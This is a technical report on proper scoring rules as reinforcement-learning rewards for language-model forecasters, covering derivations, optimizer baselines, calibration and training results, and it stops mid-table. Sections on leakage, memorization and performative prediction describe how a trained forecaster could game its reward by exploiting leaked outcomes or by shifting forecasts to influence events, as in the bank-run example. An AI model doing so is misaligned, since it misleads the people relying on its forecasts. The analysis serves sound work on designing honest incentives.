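# Proper scoring rules as reinforcement learning rewards for probabilistic forecasts

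## What a scoring rule promises and how reinforcement learning uses it

A proper scoring rule is a formula that scores a probability forecast against the eventual outcome, so that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. Meteorologists devised such rules to judge rain forecasts. Economists use them to encourage experimental subjects to report their beliefs honestly, and forecasting tournaments use them to rank contestants. More recently, researchers have used them as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high rewards. Here the models are large language models and the answers are forecasts, such as the probability that an inflation figure exceeds 4 percent or that a candidate wins a runoff.

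Proper scoring rules are attractive because nobody has to know the right probability to use them. Scoring an election forecast, for example, requires only the forecast and the winner. But the rules guarantee only that the right probability scores best on average, and training adds an optimizer and a finite set of questions, either of which can weaken that guarantee.

### One question, several reports

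Suppose a forecaster reports a probability p for an event whose true probability is 0.7. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Under the Brier reward, −(p − y)², a report of 0.9 earns −0.01 if the event happens and −0.81 if it does not, for an average of 0.7 × (−0.01) + 0.3 × (−0.81) = −0.25. The table gives the average reward for other reports and under two other rules, the log score (the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened) and the negative absolute error, −|p − y|.

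| Report | Brier reward | Log score | Negative absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.250 | −0.693 | −0.500 |
| 0.6 | −0.220 | −0.632 | −0.460 |
| 0.7 | −0.210 | −0.611 | −0.420 |
| 0.8 | −0.220 | −0.639 | −0.380 |
| 0.9 | −0.250 | −0.765 | −0.340 |
| 1.0 | −0.300 | −∞ | −0.300 |

The Brier and log columns both peak at 0.7. The average Brier reward equals −(p − 0.7)² − 0.21. The first term is the penalty for reporting a probability other than 0.7. The second comes from the randomness of the outcome, and it lowers the average reward of every forecaster who knows only that the event has a 70 percent chance.

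Absolute error fails as a grade because it rewards overclaiming. For the 70 percent event, the average score is 0.4p − 0.7, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that the best report under absolute error is 1 whenever the true probability exceeds one half and 0 whenever it falls below. They also show that, among powers of |p − y|, only the square makes the true probability the best report. For the 70 percent event, the best report is about 0.84 with an exponent of 1.5 and about 0.60 with an exponent of 3.

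### Proper and strictly proper

Let S(p, y) be the score of report p when the outcome is y, with higher scores better. If the true probability that y = 1 is q, the expected score of p is q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0). A rule is proper if, for every q, no report has a higher expected score than q itself. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

Suppose a rule gives a reward of 1 when the reported probability is on the correct side of 0.5, and 0 otherwise. For an event with a 70 percent chance of happening, the honest report of 0.7 earns 0.7 on average, but so do reports of 0.51 and 0.99. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives a model no reason to prefer the honest report to the other two.

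Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that much of the statistical literature treats a score as a penalty, so lower is better. Rewards need the opposite sign, so this report uses scores where higher is better. The one exception is the Brier score when used for evaluation, which keeps its customary form (p − y)², where lower is better. The Brier reward is −(p − y)².

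For smooth rules on yes-or-no questions, one function accounts for the peak at the truth. Call it the weight function, w(p). As the report rises, the score changes with slope (1 − p)w(p) if the event happens and −p·w(p) if it does not. Averaging the two slopes gives

q(1 − p)w(p) − (1 − q)p·w(p) = (q − p)w(p).

With a positive w, this is positive while the report is below q and negative once it is above, so the expected score peaks at q. The converse holds too: Buja and colleagues show that every differentiable proper rule has a weight function of this kind, never negative, and that the rule is strictly proper when w is positive almost everywhere. These are the three rules that recur most often in work on language models:

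| Rule | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | w(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | −(1 − p)² | −p² | 2 |
| Log | ln p | ln(1 − p) | 1 / (p(1 − p)) |
| Spherical | p / √(p² + (1 − p)²) | (1 − p) / √(p² + (1 − p)²) | (p² + (1 − p)²)^(−3/2) |

The spherical score gets its name from geometry. Its expected value is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the stated and true probability vectors, as Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*.

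The weight also determines how much a small misreport reduces the expected score, which is about ½w(q)(p − q)². Being off by 0.1 on the 70 percent event loses exactly 0.01 under the Brier reward. Under the log score, where w(0.7) is about 4.8, the approximation gives a loss of 0.024, and the true losses are 0.022 for reporting 0.6 and 0.028 for reporting 0.8.

Buja and colleagues offer a second reading, in terms of decisions. Imagine people who each act only if the probability exceeds some threshold c: one grower covers the crop at a 10 percent chance of frost, another waits for 40 percent. The penalty under a proper rule is an average of the losses that such people suffer from relying on the forecast, and w(c) sets how much the threshold c counts. The Brier reward counts all thresholds equally. The weight of the log score grows without limit near 0 and 1, which becomes important in choosing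 between them. (Buja and colleagues list the Brier weight as 1 where the table has 2; a constant factor does not change which report is best.)

The squared rule comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scoring scheme that would give forecasters no reason for "hedging" or "playing the system". His version sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, including both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice (p − y)² on a yes-or-no question. Published Brier scores still use both scales. I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952.

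In 1971 Leonard Savage described the whole family of proper scoring rules using a convex curve G(p) over the interval from 0 to 1. The score comes from the tangent to the curve at the reported probability. The tangent's height at 1 is the score if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the score if it does not, so the expected score is its height at the true probability q. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so the expected score is at most G(q), which a report of q achieves. For the Brier reward, G(p) = −p(1 − p), and in general w is the second derivative of G. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, which became a standard journal article in 2007, proved the result rigorously and extended it to general kinds of outcome, including numbers and whole distributions.

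### From a score to an update

Language models were trained with the log score long before anyone trained them to forecast. Ordinary training on text maximizes the log of the probability that the model assigns to each next word or word fragment, so the score applies directly to the model's internal probabilities. A forecaster trained by reinforcement learning instead writes its probability as text, such as "70%", and the score applies to that written number.

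Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B this way on 7,076 questions drawn from news events. Their loop is typical:

1. The model receives a question and information from before a cutoff date.
2. It writes out some reasoning and ends with a probability. Sampling involves chance, so a second attempt can reach a different number. Turtel and colleagues draw eight attempts per question. Each one is a rollout, and the eight together form a group.
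3. A separate resolver supplies the outcome from news published after the cutoff. The events have already resolved by the time of training, so nobody has to wait for them.
4. The scoring rule turns each stated probability and the outcome into a reward. Nothing grades the reasoning itself.
5. The optimizer turns the rewards into advantages, numbers that set how strongly to reinforce or discourage each rollout.
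6. An update to the model's parameters makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Some systems have the model research a question before forecasting. In *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model searches a dated news archive, opens articles and runs code, then gives a probability. It repeats this at several dates before each event resolves.

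The update in the last step follows the policy gradient. The model counts as a policy π with parameters θ, a probability distribution over responses o to a question x, and the gradient of its expected reward J is

∇J(θ) = E[ A · ∇ log π(o | x) ],

where A is the advantage. The slope of the scoring rule appears nowhere in it. The optimizer never calculates that 0.9 should move toward 0.7; it compares the rewards of reports that the model happened to produce and shifts probability among them.

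Optimizers subtract a baseline from the reward to make the gradient estimates less noisy. If the raw reward served as A, the estimates would be very noisy, because Brier rewards are never positive and the update would discourage every imperfect response, good ones less than bad ones. Any baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, so ∇ log π averages to zero.

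The common optimizers differ mainly in the baseline. Suppose four rollouts on the same question produce forecasts of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the event happens. Their Brier rewards are −0.25, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.01, with a mean of −0.1275.

| Optimizer | Advantage of a rollout with reward r | Advantage of the 0.9 report |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) | r minus the prediction of a trained value network | +0.20, if the network predicts −0.21 |
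| RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) | r minus the mean reward of the other rollouts | +0.157 |
| ReMax | r minus the reward of the response built from the likeliest word at each step | +0.08, if that response reports 0.7 |
| GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) | r minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation | +1.33 |
| Dr. GRPO | r minus the group mean | +0.118 |

In GRPO, a small constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero. PPO and GRPO clip their updates, which limits how much the policy can change on one batch of rollouts.

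The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, so it is not quite a legitimate baseline. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that this is harmless, because centering on the group mean only scales the expected advantage by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. With four rollouts the factor is 3/4, which matches the ratio of 0.1175 to 0.157. The division in GRPO, however, can change the report that training favors.

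The 0.9 report earned the most in this group, so training reinforces it the most, even though the true probability was 0.7. If the event had not happened, the same report would have received a centered advantage of −0.3325. Weighting the two cases by 0.7 and 0.3 gives an average advantage of −0.0175 for the 0.9 and 0.5 reports, +0.0125 for the 0.6 report and +0.0225 for the 0.7 report. The scoring rule therefore favors the honest report of 0.7 only on average, and a single question gives the optimizer only one of the two outcomes.

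### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70 percent of the events it rates at 70 percent happen. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. To compute it, we sort the forecasts into bins, usually ten, and take the absolute difference in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

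Suppose a model forecasts 100 events. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to 60 of them, of which 36 happen, and 0.2 to the other 40, of which 8 happen. The 0.2 forecasts match the observed frequency exactly, while the 0.7 forecasts are too high by 0.1. Since the 0.7 forecasts make up 60% of the total, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

Low ECE alone proves little. A model that answered 0.44 to every question, the overall rate at which these events happened, would have an ECE of zero and would tell nobody anything. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that expose this:

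Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between forecasts and frequencies, here 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006, so higher values mean worse calibration. Resolution is the average squared gap between each forecast group's frequency and the overall rate, here 0.6 × (0.60 − 0.44)² + 0.4 × (0.20 − 0.44)² = 0.0384. Uncertainty, 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.2464, depends only on the events. The score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.006 − 0.0384 + 0.2464 = 0.214. For the constant forecast, reliability and resolution are both zero, so the score is 0.2464. This decomposition is exact when all the forecasts in a group are the same number, and Waghmare and Ziegel give the corresponding one for any proper rule.

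Brier's first example illustrates the same point with ten actual forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A constant forecast of 30 percent would have scored 0.21, while the actual forecasts, which separated wet occasions from dry ones, scored about 0.095 (both halved to fit the formula used here). Studies of language models often add AUC-ROC, which measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not.

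### Honest relative to what

The phrase "true probability" is easier to accept for dice than for an election that takes place once. Someone who has seen a private poll and someone who has not should give different probabilities, and both can be right. The theory allows for this. According to a theorem that Waghmare and Ziegel set out, a scoring rule is proper exactly when, whatever information the forecaster has, the best report is the probability of the outcome given that information. In this setting, a model's report is honest if it equals the probability given the information the model has. This definition does not address whether the model holds a belief that it could conceal.

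When a model does its own research, its honest forecast therefore depends on what it chose to read. Suppose the archive contains an article that reveals whether our 70 percent event is really a 90 percent event or a 50 percent one, each equally likely. Under the Brier reward, a model that reads the article and reports honestly averages −0.17. A model that misses it averages −0.21 if it honestly reports 0.7, and −0.22 if it reports 0.8 instead. Ye and colleagues call the 0.04 lost by missing the article the information gap and the further 0.01 lost by misreporting the reporting gap. They prove that the expected shortfall under any strictly proper rule splits into these two parts. The reward reflects only their sum, so a rising score during training can come from better reading, more honest reporting, or a gain in one that outweighs a loss in the other.

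## Checking that the honesty guarantee survives the policy gradient

A policy gradient with a strictly proper reward favors the honest report on average, but only under conditions that a training setup can violate without causing a visible error.

### The expected update

Take one question whose true probability is q, given what the model has read. Let ρ(p) be the chance that the policy reports p, and let S̄(p) be the expected score of that report. The expected reward J is the sum of ρ(p)·S̄(p) over all possible reports. Only ρ depends on the model's parameters, so

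∇J = Σ ∇ρ(p) · S̄(p) = E[ S(p, y) · ∇ log ρ(p) ].

The second equality holds only if the outcome is independent of the sampled report, given the question and the evidence.

A simplified policy-gradient update multiplies ρ(p) by exp(η·A(p)) at each step, where A(p) is the expected advantage and η the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The log ratio of the honest report's probability to a rival's therefore grows by η·(S̄(q) − S̄(p)) per step. This increase is positive for every rival under a strictly proper rule, and it equals η(p − q)² under the Brier reward. A real language model shares its parameters across all questions, so its updates only roughly follow this formula.

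Centering keeps the direction of the expected gradient. For a rollout with reward rᵢ in a group of G,

rᵢ − group mean = (1 − 1/G)·rᵢ − (1/G)·(sum of the other rewards).

Multiplying both sides by ∇ log ρ(pᵢ) and averaging turns the first term into (1 − 1/G)∇J and the second into zero. The second result takes an extra step to show because all rollouts in a group share one outcome, so their rewards are correlated. For any fixed outcome, the other reports are independent of report i and ∇ log ρ(pᵢ) averages to zero, so its products with the other rewards also average to zero.

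Bereket and Leskovec derived the factor for yes-or-no questions, and Ye and colleagues proved it for any number of outcomes. It is 7/8 for groups of eight and 15/16 for groups of 16, so centering acts like a slightly lower learning rate. RLOO's leave-one-out baseline multiplies each centered advantage by G/(G − 1), which cancels the factor exactly.

Suppose a policy reports 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 equally often for a 70 percent event. Its average Brier reward is −0.2325, while the honest report of 0.7 averages −0.21, so the honest report's true advantage is 0.0225. In random groups of four, its centered advantage averages 0.0169, while its leave-one-out advantage averages 0.0225. Centering gave 0.0225 in the earlier example because that group contained each report exactly once. Dividing by the group's standard deviation means the average advantage is no longer proportional to the true advantage,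 and it worsened the forecasts when Ye and colleagues tested it.

Their proof assumes fixed evidence, but the rollouts in an AlphaBet group run their own searches and read different articles. The same algebra works if each rollout, including its searches, counts as one long response. The policy gradient is then the gradient of the total score, so it credits good searching and honest reporting together.

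### Keeping the outcome out of reach

Ye and colleagues state the no-leakage requirement in two parts. First, the model's evidence and notes must contain no information about the outcome beyond what was published by the forecast date. A search tool that returns an article written after the event violates this part. Second, the model's report must contain no information about the outcome beyond what is in that evidence and those notes. A model that has memorized the event from its original training text violates this requirement.

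On a 70 percent event, a model that finds a leaked answer can report 0 or 1 and raise its average Brier reward from −0.21 to 0. The informative article in the earlier example added only 0.04. Training therefore favors spotting leaks over forecasting, even though the scoring rule is working as designed, since a report of 1 is honest for a model that has seen that the event happened. The damage appears in use, when the leaks are gone but the model may still make extreme reports.

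For AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues started from a model released on July 28, 2025 and trained it on forecasts dated from August 1 onward. The search tool returned only articles dated up to the forecast date, and the reading tool checked the date again. The dates came from article metadata or, if that was missing, the time of collection, so the tools could still let through a misdated article. The team removed cases with known date errors or evidence that revealed the answer. Turtel and colleagues also hid the forecast from the resolver that decides each outcome, so that the forecast could not influence its own grade.

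### Forecasts that change the event

The average Brier reward is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the event's true probability. Normally the forecaster cannot affect the second term. But if people act on the forecast, q depends on p, and the forecaster can gain by making the event more predictable.

Suppose an event has probability 0.7 when the forecast is 0.7, and each 10-percentage-point increase in the forecast raises that probability by 3 points. A forecast of 0.85 then raises the probability to 0.745 and earns an expected reward of −0.201, compared with −0.210 for the honest forecast of 0.7. The expected reward is highest at 0.85, which overstates the resulting probability by 0.105.

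*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines a report as honest in this setting if it matches the probability that holds once the report is out. The paper proves that for every strictly proper rule, some pattern of influence makes a dishonest report optimal, even when exactly one honest report exists. Under mild assumptions about how the world responds, the probability that an honest report other than 0 or 1 is optimal is zero. For the Brier reward, the gap between the optimal report and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 0.5. In the example, this bound is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which equals the actual gap.

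Oesterheld and colleagues give a more alarming example, in which a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. With the response curve they chose, publishing a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would make that the true probability. But the expected Brier reward is highest for a forecast of 100 percent. That forecast makes a run 94.6 percent likely and earns −0.054, while an honest forecast of 10 percent earns −0.09.

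Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the misreport as small as desired, but the penalty for a given error must vary exponentially across the probability range. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the misreport arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and gives a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a yes-or-no model with audits.

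Whether training leads to honest reports also depends on the optimizer. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that differentiating the score directly, with the sampled outcome held fixed, leads toward honest reports under suitable conditions. At 0.85 in the example above, this gradient averages −2 × (0.85 − 0.745) = −0.21, which pushes the report down toward 0.7. A policy gradient, the method used to train language-model forecasters, instead reinforces any report that scored well, including those that did so by influencing the event, so it settles at 0.85.

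Training on resolved events removes the incentive to influence the outcome, because the outcome was settled before the model answered. The incentive returns if a developer trains on live forecasts that people read. Even a model trained on resolved events can be wrong in use if people react to its forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylized Covid example in which no single forecast can be correct, because officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds 50 percent, and distancing always works.

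A pair of conditional forecasts, such as many cases without distancing and few with it, can be accurate when the forecast affects the outcome only through the officials' choice. But Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules still fail in general to elicit such forecasts, because the forecast can influence which condition occurs. One of their remedies is to score the forecast by an unbiased estimate of its distance from the distribution it produces.

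### Repeated questions and narrow groups

The derivation averages over possible outcomes, but a resolved question has only one outcome, which stays the same each time the question is repeated. Across many different events that each have a 70 percent chance, the best report is 0.7, but for a single event that happened, the Brier reward is always −(1 − p)², which is highest when the reported probability p is 1. A model that can recognize individual questions can therefore raise its training reward by memorizing answers.

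The simplest protection is to avoid repeating questions. Turtel and colleagues trained for 200 steps with a batch size of 32. If the batch size counts questions, they drew 6,400 questions from a pool of 7,076, less than one full pass. More passes don't always ruin calibration, though. Bereket and Leskovec trained the small open model Qwen3-4B for 16 passes over roughly 6,000 questions about gene experiments. With centered rewards, its forecasts for held-out genes had an ECE of only 0.036. A low learning rate and a small KL penalty may have helped.

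Scoring several forecasts of the same event, made on different dates, is legitimate. Each forecast has its own correct probability given the news at the time, and the expected total score is the sum of the individual expected scores even when the forecasts share an outcome. However, the additional forecasts do not add new outcomes. AlphaBet's 3,965 dated training tasks come from only 1,028 events.

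The gradient also requires the rollouts in a group to report different probabilities. If they all report 0.9, their rewards are equal and every centered advantage is zero. If they report only 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 for an event with a 70 percent chance, the average update favors 0.85 and cannot directly reinforce 0.7 until some rollout reports it.

### Several updates from one batch

The proof also assumes that the policy being updated is the one that produced the rollouts. To save computation, trainers often make several updates per batch, so the two policies differ after the first update. PPO and GRPO correct for this by weighting each token (a word or word fragment) by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. They also use clipping, which stops a token from contributing to the gradient once its ratio has moved more than a set distance from 1 in the direction the advantage favors. Discarding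 these contributions can bias the average update.

Bereket and Leskovec tested whether clipping biases forecasts. They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate, and trained a minimal model that picks a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. With centered rewards, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.002 after training with one update per batch. With ten clipped updates per batch, it was 0.005 at both the usual clipping threshold of 0.2 and an extreme threshold of 0.001. ECE rose from 0.005 to 0.008 with PPO and from 0.002 to 0.004 with RLOO. These differences are too small to matter in practice.

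The gene experiments with Qwen3-4B used eight clipped updates per batch, and ECE stayed between 0.036 and 0.040 for centered GRPO, RLOO and PPO. This is encouraging but weaker evidence, because there was no unclipped run for comparison. Both experiments used the log score, yes-or-no questions and no web research. AlphaBet clips asymmetrically, at 0.20 below and 0.28 above, and nobody has isolated the effect of this asymmetry on forecasts.

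In theory, the bias should be small when updates are small. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows, for a simplified model, that clipping affects only terms proportional to the square of the step size. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) bounds the chance of reaching a clipping threshold δ by √(2·KL)/δ, where KL measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. With a KL of 0.0002 and a threshold of 0.2, the chance is at most 10 percent. With the same KL and a threshold of 0.001, the bound exceeds one and is uninformative, so the simulation is the only evidence for that threshold.

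Clipping may do more harm by narrowing the range of sampled responses. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that clipping the updates for better-than-average responses makes a language model's output less varied, while clipping those for worse-than-average responses makes it more varied. The effect appears even with random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also finds that under random rewards clipping reduces variety but provides no useful learning signal. Both teams studied mathematical reasoning, and their random rewards did not depend on the response. The size of the effect could differ in forecasting, where a surprising outcome pushes the whole group toward higher or lower reports. Tracking the spread of reports within each group would reveal any narrowing.

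### Finding evidence and using it

AlphaBet applies such training to a model that also chooses its evidence. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket, using the Brier reward and groups of 16. They tested it on 230 events from the benchmark Forecast-Dojo, each forecast on several dates, and 343 questions from another benchmark, FutureX, all from March to May 2026. Many questions had more than two options, so the Brier scores below use Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2.

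| Model | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier score | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| AlphaBet, one date per training event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per training event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

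Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. Compared with single-date training, it improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed, and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Some of the difference may come from less repetition, because both versions had the same number of rollouts per training step and the single-date version revisited each task about four times as often. A version that carried notes from one date to the next scored 0.630 on Forecast-Dojo, slightly worse than the version that started afresh. Each date's reward went only to that date's forecast, so the model got no credit for notes that helped later.

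The improvement could come from a smaller information gap, a smaller reporting gap or both. Let q be the best forecast from everything in the archive by that date, q_H the best forecast from what the model actually read, and p its report. The shortfall in score splits as

S(q, y) − S(p, y) = [S(q, y) − S(q_H, y)] + [S(q_H, y) − S(p, y)].

Without leaks, the first bracket averages to the information gap and the second to the reporting gap. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier reward, these gaps are the averages of (q − q_H)² and (q_H − p)². The reporting gap includes misunderstanding as well as dishonesty, since a model that reads the right article but misunderstands it also reports something other than q_H.

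Ye and colleagues separated the two by swapping evidence. They saved the articles and search results that the untrained and trained models had collected for each Forecast-Dojo task, leaving out the models' reasoning. Four models then made forecasts without tools, both from each collection and from the question alone. Each combination of model and collected evidence produced 12,752 forecasts. The table gives the Brier scores.

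| Model making the forecast | Evidence from untrained model | Evidence from AlphaBet | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

AlphaBet's evidence helped every model, by 0.011 to 0.016, so its searches found material that was useful to other models too. Training improved its use of evidence much more than its searches. Given identical evidence, AlphaBet beat the untrained model by 0.058 to 0.060, about four-fifths of the total improvement from 0.702 to 0.628. More than half of that advantage, 0.035, remained without any evidence, so much of what AlphaBet learned was to make better default forecasts.

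The swap does not account for the whole improvement. The gap between the models was 0.105 when they did their own research, but 0.074 in the swap. Most of that difference comes from the untrained model, which scored 0.731 when it did its own research and 0.702 when it read its saved evidence. Scoring may explain part of this, because an unusable answer received the worst possible score in the main test but counted as equal probability on every option in the swap.

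### The optimum and the end of a training run

Even when every condition holds, the guarantee covers only the direction of the average update, so a training run may stop well short of the optimum. In the simplified update above, the honest report gains on a rival in proportion to (p − q)², so large errors disappear long before small ones. With a step size of 10 and no noise, an honest report of 0.7 needs about 23 updates to become ten times as likely as a rival report of 0.6 that started out equally likely, and about 2,300 updates if the rival is 0.69.

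Turtel and colleagues observed differences of this kind when they trained the same model with five strictly proper rewards, all of which have the same optimal report. They kept the data, the number of steps and the other settings fixed. After 200 steps, ECE on new questions ranged from 0.043 to 0.095, compared with 0.110 before training. They ran each reward only once in this comparison and did not tune the settings for each one, so some of the variation may come from chance or from settings that suited some rules better than others.

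## Choosing among the Brier, log and other rules

The best report is the same under every strictly proper rule, but the penalty for deviating from it differs. Training usually stops before every forecast reaches its best value, so the choice of rule affects which errors the optimizer removes first.

### Where each rule penalizes errors

The weight function w determines the charge. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) gives the exact formula. If the true probability is q and the report is p, then

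expected loss = ∫ |q − c|·w(c) dc, over the thresholds c between p and q.

Suppose the true chance of frost is 30 percent and the forecast is 20 percent. Growers who cover their crops when the chance of frost reaches 10 percent, or only when it reaches 40 percent, would make the same decision with either number. The error changes the decision only for growers with thresholds between 20 and 30 percent, and the formula adds up their losses, weighted by w. Under the Brier reward, where w is 2 everywhere, the total is 0.01.

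Buja and colleagues introduced a family of rules that lets a developer choose which forecast probabilities get the most weight. The weight function is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1), as in the beta distribution. Setting α = β = 1 gives the Brier reward up to a constant factor, and the log score is the limit as both parameters fall to 0. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows that every rule in the family with positive α and β is strictly proper. Beta(2,8) centers the weight on 0.2 and Beta(8,8) centers it on 0.5, each with a standard deviation of about 0.12.

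| Rule | w(0.01) | w(0.1) | w(0.5) | w(0.9) | w(0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log | 101 | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 | 101 |
| Spherical | 1.03 | 1.35 | 2.83 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.67 | 3.44 | 0.28 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Beta(8,8) | below 0.001 | 0.002 | 3.14 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |

The scale of a rule is arbitrary, so comparisons are more informative within a rule than across rules. If one forecaster reports 3 percent for a 1 percent event and another reports 52 percent for a 50 percent event, both lose 0.0004 on average under the Brier reward, relative to reporting the true probability. Under the log score, the first loses 0.0092 and the second 0.0008.

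The rules also differ in how heavily they penalize a single confident mistake. The next table shows the penalty, relative to a perfect score, for putting the stated probability on the outcome that did not occur. Beta(2,8) has two rows because it is not symmetric.

| Rule | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.250 | 0.810 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Log | 0.693 | 2.303 | 4.605 | 6.908 |
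| Spherical | 0.293 | 0.890 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.201 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Beta(2,8), wrongly expecting the event | 0.189 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Beta(2,8), wrongly ruling it out | 0.009 | 0.589 | 0.797 | 0.800 |

If an event doesn't happen, raising its forecast probability from 0.9 to 0.999 triples the log penalty but increases the Brier penalty by 23 percent. Under the Beta(8,8) rule, the same change adds almost nothing to the penalty. The Beta(2,8) rule heavily penalizes low probabilities for events that then happen, but penalizes false alarms lightly.

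### Five rewards for one model

Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with the log, Brier, spherical, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8) scoring rules as rewards. They used Dr. GRPO with no KL penalty, and kept the 7,076 training questions and all other settings the same for every rule. They clipped forecasts to the range 0.001 to 0.999, so the log penalty could not exceed about 6.9.

The test set had 965 other questions about politics, economics, business, science and sports, with forecasts made 7 to 90 days ahead. The events happened in 28.5 percent of cases, so a constant forecast of 0.285 would have had a Brier score of 0.204. Turtel and colleagues sampled five forecasts per question and pooled them, with these results:

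| Reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score | ECE | AUC-ROC | Average response, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |
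| Untrained model | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |

Training helped under every rule. Brier training lowered the Brier score by 0.021 (95 percent confidence interval 0.012 to 0.031), and log training did almost exactly as well. Beta(8,8) training lowered it by 0.013 (0.001 to 0.026). These intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, and each result comes from only one run.

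Training a model on a scoring rule doesn't always give it the best score by that rule. The log-trained model had the best log score and the Brier-trained model the best Brier score, but none of the other three models was best by the rule it was trained on. When Turtel and colleagues scored every model's pooled forecasts by all five rules, the Brier-trained model also had the best spherical and Beta(8,8) scores, and the log-trained model had the best Beta(2,8) score. The model trained on Beta(8,8) had the worst Beta(8,8) score of the five. When they instead took the median of the five forecasts for each question, the Brier-trained model had a slightly better log score (−0.503) than the log-trained model (−0.505).

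Beta(8,8) probably did poorly because its weight is concentrated near 0.5. At 0.1 the weight is less than a thousandth of its value at 0.5, so correcting a forecast from 0.15 to 0.05 would barely have raised the expected reward. This is a serious weakness on a question set where most events did not happen. An unsuitable learning rate could also be a cause, since nobody tuned the settings for each rule.

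The differences in response length are harder to explain, because no reward depended on length. The Beta(8,8) model's responses were about seven times as long as the spherical model's. Longer responses take more computation, so the runs had the same number of steps but used different amounts of computation.

### Bias, information and noise

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score but make different kinds of error. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates three sources of error and illustrates them with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and the forecaster gives the probability of two heads. The Brier scores below follow from the paper's examples.

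| Forecaster | Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
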